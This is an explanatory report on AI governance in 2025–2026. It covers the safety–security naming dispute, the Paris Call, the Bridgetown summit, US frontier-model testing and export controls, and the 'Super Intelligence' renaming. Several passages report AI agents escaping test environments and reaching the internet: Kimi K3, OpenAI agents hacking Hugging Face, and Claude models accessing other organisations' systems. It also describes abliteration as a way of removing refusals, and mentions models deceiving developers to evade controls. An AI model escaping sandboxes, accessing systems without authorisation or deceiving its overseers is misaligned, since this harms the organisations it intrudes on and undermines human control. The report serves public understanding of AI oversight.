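The code separates "safety mitigations", such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, from "security mitigations", which protect the model's weights from theft. British officials had made nearly the same distinction in 2023. The European drafters kept it but focused on far fewer harms.

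California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These include deaths or injuries from loss of control, and cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The theft of a model's weights also counts if someone is hurt as a result, though the British definitions of 2023 would have called that a security failure. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. American developers had to report "safety incidents" to state officials while the federal center they dealt with avoided the term.

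The International AI Safety Report also kept the term in its title. The second report, by scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

### What happens in translation

Much of this argument over words is hard to express in Chinese, where one word, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety and security. The terms for food safety, national security and cybersecurity all use it. A Chinese newspaper can translate "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" with the same characters, in which case its readers would not notice that Britain had changed the name.

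A United Nations meeting in November 2026 was called the Special Summit on AI Safety in English. 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, called it a summit on 人工智能安全, "AI *anquan*". Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", a translator who hadn't checked the official title could correctly have written "AI Security". The same report quotes Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, as saying that *anquan* and inclusion cannot be separated. "Safety" is the natural reading because she was hosting a summit on safety, but the Chinese sentence alone could mean either.

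The ambiguity matters more when the speaker is a Chinese official. An English translator has to render *anquan* as either "safety", which British or American readers may take to mean accidents and loss of control, or "security", which they may take to mean hackers and hostile states. The official may have meant all of these. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024, covers unreliable models, cyberattacks and the manipulation of public opinion together. A translated statement about "AI safety" is therefore weak evidence that Beijing shares the Bletchley agenda, and one about "AI security" is equally weak evidence that it has adopted the newer British or American agenda. The edit from "Safe" to "Secure" in the New Delhi text probably meant little to the Chinese delegation, because both phrases can be translated using *anquan*.

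French officials have a similar but smaller problem. French has two nouns, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but in AI policy officials tend to use *sécurité* for both safety and security, as in the full name of INESIA, France's counterpart to the safety institutes.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The resulting text has one word, "sécurité", in its French title, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), where the official English title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), has both "safety" and "security". The UN's news service, in a later report on a video message from Macron, called the text the "Paris Call for AI Security", which correctly translates the French title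 but omits "safety" from the English one.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They gave priority to misuse, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Macron signed the text twenty-one months after his envoy, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed the idea of AI escaping human control. The text also cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway had issued, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

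The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) contains several promises that earlier declarations did not. Developers committed to having ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, when a model can do damage inside a company before the public sees it. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's refusals by editing its weights. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All sides agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and to share information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control.

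However, developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text doesn't say who decides when that is. It has no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that it sets no shared limits on risk. A company could therefore comply fully and still release a model that other companies considered far too dangerous. Stanciuc also reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked enforcement power.

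France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed on the first day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups, one of them Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch copy, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later Macron claimed the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of the AI industry. Stanciuc noted that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed on the first day. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussion.

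Eighteen leaders is far fewer than the 89 endorsers in New Delhi. The numbers are not quite comparable, because Macron held a short meeting by invitation, while India held a large summit with a text that delegations had seen in advance. The New Delhi text won support from Washington and Beijing because it listed no dangers and contained no requests. Neither government supported the Paris Call, which had both, at its launch.

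### The United Nations asks for a framework

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used the word "safety" throughout 2026. In July he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, one of the forums governments had promised in the 2025 Paris statement. He listed safety first among four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In September he warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", as paraphrased in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), and named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats to the world. He also argued that voluntary pauses in development would not work if they were isolated and nobody could verify them.

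At the General Assembly that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, the first large intergovernmental summit since Bletchley with "AI safety" in its title. At the close Guterres said, "we need a common foundation for AI safety", and asked governments for a multilateral risk management framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report from the UN's news service, lists what the framework would contain: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage these on their own.

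Reports differ on how much Guterres asked for. According to the UN, he asked governments to "begin discussions" on the framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop it within a year, and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline in its headline. Both accounts may be accurate if he wanted talks to start now and finish by the end of 2027. A year would be very fast for a binding text but is realistic for another set of voluntary principles.

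"Safety" covered more in Bridgetown than it had in Paris two weeks before. Delegates discussed keeping frontier models under human control, but they also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and their closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged more investment in the Global South. A UN scientific panel had just reported that models work worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. When a safeguard works in English but fails in a creole, that is a safety problem by any definition. A chip shortage is a safety problem only indirectly, because a country without chips cannot test the models its citizens use. Mottley agreed that a small state should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and wanted it to be a condition of sale.

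The next day Guterres spoke to the Security Council about AI, mostly about its use in war. He warned against putting AI into the command systems for nuclear weapons and asked again for a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that the companies building these systems should be accountable for them, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are for their products. Over the two days he treated AI as a matter of safety, development and international security, and asked for much the same oversight each time.

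In his message to Bridgetown, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a country's market, which would be one way to enforce such rules. That could put pressure on Google and Meta without Washington's agreement, but it would also invite the kind of retaliation JD Vance had hinted at in Paris. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so he will not be there to negotiate any of this.

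## US testing of frontier models in 2026, under the name of security

The US government did not sign the Paris Call at its launch, but five months earlier it had made an American company take two AI models off the market. Neither the British nor the American AI Safety Institute ever had the power to do that. Donald Trump's administration acted in the name of national security, after models with strong hacking abilities worried officials who had promised to leave the industry alone.

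### Models that can hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company held back a full public release. It first gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security holes, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A head start like this can let a bank, for example, repair flaws in its software before a criminal with the same model finds them and breaks in. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that Mythos drove the government's discussions that spring. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was also good at hacking, added to the concern.

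The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had in effect blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Yet by April the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using the company's Mythos model, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). That month Collin Burns, who had just left Anthropic, became director of CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute. The administration pushed him out after four days and appointed Chris Fall.

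On 5 May the center announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, but Elon Musk's xAI had stayed out of the institute's earlier work. Axios used the old word, "safety", in its headline, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), while Fall's statement was about "measurement science" and the "national security implications" of frontier AI.

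### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in May, with the heads of leading AI companies present, but he abruptly cancelled the event. He said he worried that the order had become a "blocker" to innovation, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). The article also mentions reports of infighting and notes that several executives could not come at such short notice. The draft had asked developers to give the government 90 days' access to a new model before its release. After the industry complained of overregulation, Trump signed an order on 2 June that asks for up to 30 days.

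#### Which models it covers, and who tests them

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. Trump told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models are above it. On a strict reading, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

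A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer gives federal agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems first. The order's examples of such operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The procedure resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos in April, except that officials now help decide who gets the model early.

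The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The first draft had not mentioned the director. The order does not name CAISI, although the center already had testing agreements with five developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the order leaves the funding and the division of technical work unclear. The government was also short of staff. Trump told officials to hire cyber specialists through the US Tech Force, a recruitment scheme that had brought in ten employees by late May, according to Defense One.

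#### The risks it names

Trump named three specific dangers: cyberattacks on government and private systems, criminals who use AI to break into computers, and adversaries who steal American technology. He also wrote of "new national security considerations" and "any and all threats to our country", which could cover almost anything. He did not name loss of control, biological weapons, chemical weapons or social harms, and he did not use the word "safety".

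In one section he tells the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI agents to get into computers illegally. This assumes that a person sent the agent. Nobody had sent the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face the following month, and it is unclear whom a prosecutor would charge.

Officials could still learn something about loss of control from the cyber benchmark, because an AI system would probably need hacking skills to escape from its operators' computers, though the benchmark would not measure how likely a model was to try.

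Trump did address control three days later, in a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the memorandum also departed from earlier guidance by demanding rigorous testing. But these requirements protect military and intelligence personnel from unreliable systems, and do not apply to models that companies sell to the public.

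The Congressional Research Service saw the order as continuing a shift from AI safety to AI security. It defined AI security as protecting AI from external threats, much as British officials had in 2023. This definition fits Trump's passages on theft, but most of the order is about protecting other computers from AI.

Some commentators expected the order to lead to mandatory controls. One critic, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it a major win for the administration's "safety contingent" over the faction around David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, but thought it a mistake that prepared the way for licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* made a similar prediction more approvingly, arguing that a government benchmark was the "scaffolding" a mandatory system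 would need. Trump had explicitly ruled out such a system in section 3(c), writing that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But he did not tell officials what to do if they found a model too dangerous to release.

### Export controls on two models

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version, with extra safeguards, of its new model Mythos 5. Late on Friday 12 June, it disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from using them, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune (*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

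The ban on foreigners led to a shutdown for Americans too because it covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Export law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export", so the ban applied to a German engineer in Texas as much as to a customer in Berlin. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

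In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models "aren't safe for public consumption". "Safe" was the reporter's word. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls on 30 June, he referred to "diversion risks", an export-law term for technology reaching the wrong people, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added more safeguards while the controls were in place, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, so the government had used an export rule to get what officials in 2024 would have called a safety improvement.

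The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules restrict the release of controlled technology, and a foreigner might obtain some by questioning a model. But the model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as release. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes this problem and considers whether the department could have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

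A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and were punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. But two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. This weakens the suspicion that the quarrel explains the government's actions, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from it that Anthropic had not been a special case. The quarrel may still have affected how harshly officials acted, since OpenAI was allowed a limited release, while Anthropic's models were banned for everybody.

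### Licensing in practice

Two companies had now let the government decide who could use their newest models, within a month of an order stating that it did not create a licence. OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become "the long-term default", but that the arrangement was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

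In October Adam Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system in an analysis for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls showed developers what the government could do to a model it objected to, which made the order's framework "voluntary" in name only. A company that has spent heavily on a new model is unlikely to risk having it shut down three days after launch, so it asks the government first. If it needs the government's agreement in practice before selling the model, the system works as licensing.

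The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question mattered to Britain, whose institute had temporarily lost its early access in September.

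Writers with quite different politics agree with Conner's description. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats, while the Foundation for American Innovation is a think tank on the right. When Trump signed the order, a writer at the foundation predicted an involuntary licensing system. By 26 June, the same writer considered the prediction proved, in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

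The government's leverage over developers came from export law and direct pressure, and some accounts overstate the order's role. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used its "voluntary" system to shape the release of two models within weeks. But the agencies had until 1 August to design that system, and it did not exist when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Trump also could not have created a licence by order alone. Just Security points out that he would have needed existing statutory authority or a new law.

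The administration can therefore defend section 3(c) as literally true. It can also point out that the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, applied to two models, and ended once officials judged that the risk had fallen. Governments have long restricted exports of lasers, sensors and avionics with both civilian and military uses, and the Congressional Research Service makes the same comparison. Trump presented the order as a way to get "the best and most secure technology" into use quickly while refusing "overly burdensome regulation". Thirty days is a modest delay if it lets hospitals and banks repair their software before attackers get the same tool. Keeping the benchmark secret also has a purpose, because a developer that knew it could train a model to score just below the threshold.

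This is a good reason to classify a test, but a weaker reason to leave the framework unpublished. The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish who must submit a model, who decides, and how a company can object. A formal licensing system would normally settle these points in advance. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* called the administration's case-by-case interventions a policy that never spelled out its rules. Lutnick's own announcement is also hard to reconcile with the official position. He wrote that a license "is no longer required" for foreigners to access the two models, and for 18 days that requirement had kept Americans from using them as well.

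"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how well it fits the months after August. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, had suggested that the "chaotic" ban might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

### The center stops publishing some of its work

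Citing unnamed sources, Ramkumar reported on 9 June in The Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's summary names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. These officials worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although Trump's order had mentioned only cyberattacks. Other officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

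The first objections from Congress came from Trump's own party. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA should have a large part in testing, but argued that published results help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

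#### The House bill

The day before Budd wrote, the House science committee had voted unanimously for a bill to establish the center in law. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress had provided for 2026. He then called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

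Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would keep the initials CAISI but replace "Standards" with "Security", the word Britain had chosen. In 2024 the same committee had approved a title with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. Legislators still pursued the rest of the older agenda. On the day they advanced the renaming bill, they also approved a bill on standards for tracing the origin of digital content, a task that Lutnick had left out of CAISI's mandate in 2025. Obernolte was also working with a Democrat on a broader draft that would include provisions on "frontier model safety" and override many state AI laws.

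#### A third departure

Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job, and the resignation was confirmed on the 20th (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick for an explanation. Khanna (2026) wrote in August that Fall had "resigned", but later in the letter cited public reporting that the White House had abruptly ousted both Burns and Fall. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

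Khanna's main complaint was that the center had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The White House had told the center to look for both in its AI action plan. Khanna, a Democrat, was using a Republican administration's own instructions to ask it to resume work against misinformation.

Khanna also raised the Chinese model Kimi K3. In July, CAISI and the British institute had found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. In August, during a test by another organisation, it escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. Khanna treated the escape as a danger of Chinese AI, but after the Hugging Face incident, his question about how to prevent such escapes applied equally to American developers.

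#### The Associated Press report

In November the center still had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report by Garance Burke dated 8 November, describes a "tiny" division that had lost staff and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, told Burke that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

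Critics feared that political staff would alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to detect altered results without published reports. Burke compared the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and uses it to set safety standards. The center, however, could not set binding standards even when it published its results. In September Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

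The report's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong. NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, published after the June instruction. All three are open models, which the center can test without permission. The list includes no comparable assessment of an American model after June. The testing agreements with American developers had never required publication, as the Congressional Research Service noted, and the White House's instruction made publication less likely.

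### Control incidents

The center also kept publishing guidance, and in October some of it was about loss of control. On the 20th it joined the NSA, CISA and other agencies in issuing ten practices for handling "SI control incidents". Federal agencies had been told in September to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, and CAISI had become CAISSI. NSA (2026) defined these incidents as cases in which agents take significant actions in the real world "outside of the user's intent". Its examples were agents that bypass restrictions on their network access, move sensitive data without permission, or exploit flaws they find to break into systems.

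This definition is broader than the usual meaning of loss of control, because it includes an agent that its operators can easily stop. It also does not mention an attacker. The agencies wanted organisations to prepare for, detect, contain and report misbehaviour by agents during tests, much as they would a network intrusion. Safety researchers had worried about such behaviour for years. Trump had left it out of his order in June, but after agents escaped over the summer, his intelligence and cyber agencies were treating it as a security problem.

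Two weeks later NIST published the findings of a workshop it had held in May for more than 400 people. Participants discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). These topics cover most of what officials had meant by safety in 2023, apart from social harms. On 24 November, sixteen days after the Associated Press report, the center released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, such as a novice attempting a dangerous laboratory procedure. NIST is accepting comments on the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 22 February 2027.

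## The order to call AI "Super Intelligence", September to December 2026

The "SI" in the titles of these documents goes back to a remark Donald Trump made in July 2025, at the launch of his AI action plan. He said he couldn't stand the name "artificial intelligence" because he disliked anything artificial, and that the technology was "pure genius". He returned to the subject in December 2025, when he suggested "supreme intelligence" while signing an order against state AI laws. On 19 September 2026 he opened a poll on Truth Social, his social media platform, with "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence among the options. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, had at first taken the July remark for another improvised aside.

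Three days later, on 22 September, Trump chose a different word. He told the UN General Assembly that all American documents would now say "super" instead of "artificial", and that he hoped the rest of the world's would too. "Let's see if I have any power", he added. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he then asked his followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". If that sequence is right, they were voting on a name he had already announced. He signed the executive order on 29 September.

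### What the order changes

Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump also wrote that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Existing regulations, contracts and grants are exempt, and Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that existing laws do not change. The policy applies only as far as the law permits.

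The exemptions avoid some practical problems. If a contract requires a supplier to test its "AI systems" and an agency rewrites the phrase, the supplier can ask whether its obligations have changed. A president also cannot amend a statute, and many federal laws refer to artificial intelligence, so Trump defined SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. "Super Intelligence" is therefore now the official term for email spam filters as well as the most advanced models.

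Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also asked Congress to write the new term into law. The new definition could have larger effects than the new name. If Congress changed the name and kept the definition, the same rules would cover the same systems. A definition limited to the most capable systems would fit the word "super" better, but some rules that now apply to all AI would apply to very little of it. A simple program that scores applications for a government benefit, for example, might no longer count. The 60 days ran out on 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios finished the draft in time.

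### How officials and companies took it up

After the UN speech but before the order, a State Department official told American diplomats to replace "artificial intelligence" in all "documents and positions" and to say "SI" in their remarks. Kratsios used the new term at the UN the next day.

By November the US center had its third name in three years, having changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The abbreviation gained only one letter, because the "A" and "I" that had stood for "artificial intelligence" now stand for "advancing" and "innovation". The new name also puts innovation before standards. It may not last, because the bill that the House science committee approved in June would call the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If Congress passed the bill with that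 name, the statute would override the order and the center would have "AI" in its name again.

The Pentagon faced the same problem with its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts thought the new term "more aspirational than accurate". The White House did not follow its own rule everywhere. Its web page for the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), had "Lead the World in AI" in its menu of top priorities and a link to a site called AI.Gov.

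Some officials corrected people who said "AI". On 13 November, a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States. A reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether an AI error might be the cause. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember", Mullin answered, then said he could not rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin was almost joking, but many people on social media found it absurd that he brought up the name during an emergency.

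Trump was serious about the new name in October. He called "Super Intelligence" the "highly accepted new and more accurate term" and people who refused to use it "THE ENEMY!", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The order binds only the executive branch, so newspapers and companies can still write "AI". But in 2025 the White House had kept Associated Press reporters out of some events because the agency still wrote "Gulf of Mexico" after Trump had renamed the gulf, so people who depended on the administration's goodwill had reason to worry about similar treatment.

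Several company heads adopted the term quickly. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his rocket company, SpaceXSI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the term in an interview with Bloomberg, and Mark Zuckerberg used it when he presented Meta's third-quarter results. It was a small change for Zuckerberg, since Meta had called its main AI group Superintelligence Labs since 2025. Companies had been using the word for systems they hoped to build, but Trump applied it to systems that agencies were already using.

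### What "superintelligence" meant before

"Superintelligence" had a fairly precise meaning before Trump took it up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word widely known, used it for a mind that greatly outperforms people in almost every field. Much of the book is about how hard it would be to control such a mind. A model that beats every chess player, or even every programmer, is not superintelligent in his sense if people still do better at most other things.

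In Talking Points Memo, Jason Blazakis described two schools of thought about what would follow. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect increasingly powerful AI to bring extraordinary advances in science and prosperity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that people could die out if they build something far more intelligent than themselves before they know how to control it. They fear that even a system without malice could cause this if it pursued its goals in ways its makers had not foreseen and was too capable for them to stop.

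People who feared superintelligence had also made it a political term. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Yoshua Bengio among others, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Under the order's wording, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would cover all AI, so an official who wanted to discuss the ban Bengio supported would need a different term.

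Trump used the term as praise. In the order he wrote of "limitless opportunities". Hendrix connects the renaming with Trump's wish for American dominance, quoting his slogan "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins". The British minister Kanishka Narayan used nearly the same words to give a warning in his October speech.

#### The case for the new name

Trump told the UN that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House added in its fact sheet that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking, according to Stanciuc. That reading has some basis in history. The computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, in which he and his colleagues conjectured that a machine could be made to "simulate" every feature of intelligence. By 2026 the best systems were doing things that no person had done, so "simulate"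 had become a poor description of them. But "artificial" can also mean man-made, as it does in "artificial light", and few people think that name makes the light sound fake.

The administration also argues that the name should reflect how capable the technology has become. This is reasonable for frontier models, and more so than it would have been when Trump first complained in 2025. But the argument fails for most of the systems the order covers, because the legal definition includes so many ordinary programs.

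#### The case against it

Many critics found the order silly. Blazakis took it more seriously and argued that the president had entered the dispute between the two schools. The wording favours the optimists, since "limitless opportunities" leaves out the danger that the term used to suggest. But the renaming may not make anyone more optimistic. The public may hear "SI" as just a new abbreviation, and people who know the older meaning may find the term alarming.

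The federal agencies' October guidance on "SI control incidents" dealt mostly with misbehaving software agents, which an organisation can often stop by cutting off their access. Someone who had read Bostrom might expect it to cover a superior mind escaping human control. If the agencies ever need to warn of something closer to that, the obvious name for it will already have another meaning.

### The accord with six companies

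On the day he signed the order, Trump met leading technology executives at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with six of them: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the accord was separate from the order, although Stanciuc describes the executives' signatures as part of the order. The executives therefore did not sign up to the new terminology. The accord is popularly titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

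The text is short, about a page plus the signatures. It sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training as well as after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
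- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and reaches another company's computers. Under the first layer, monitoring software should raise an alarm. The internal team should already have checked that the alarm was switched on and that someone was reading it. The outside auditor should check whether the team did this, and the board committee should hear of any failure even if the chief executive doesn't want it to.

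The example resembles recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, after reaching the internet from evaluation environments. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. In the accord, the companies agreed to make sure their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways", as Mascellino paraphrases it. They also listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks to monitor. The accord therefore covers more than Trump's June order on frontier models, and more than Howard Lutnick's 2025 list for the US center, which included the same three threats but not alignment.

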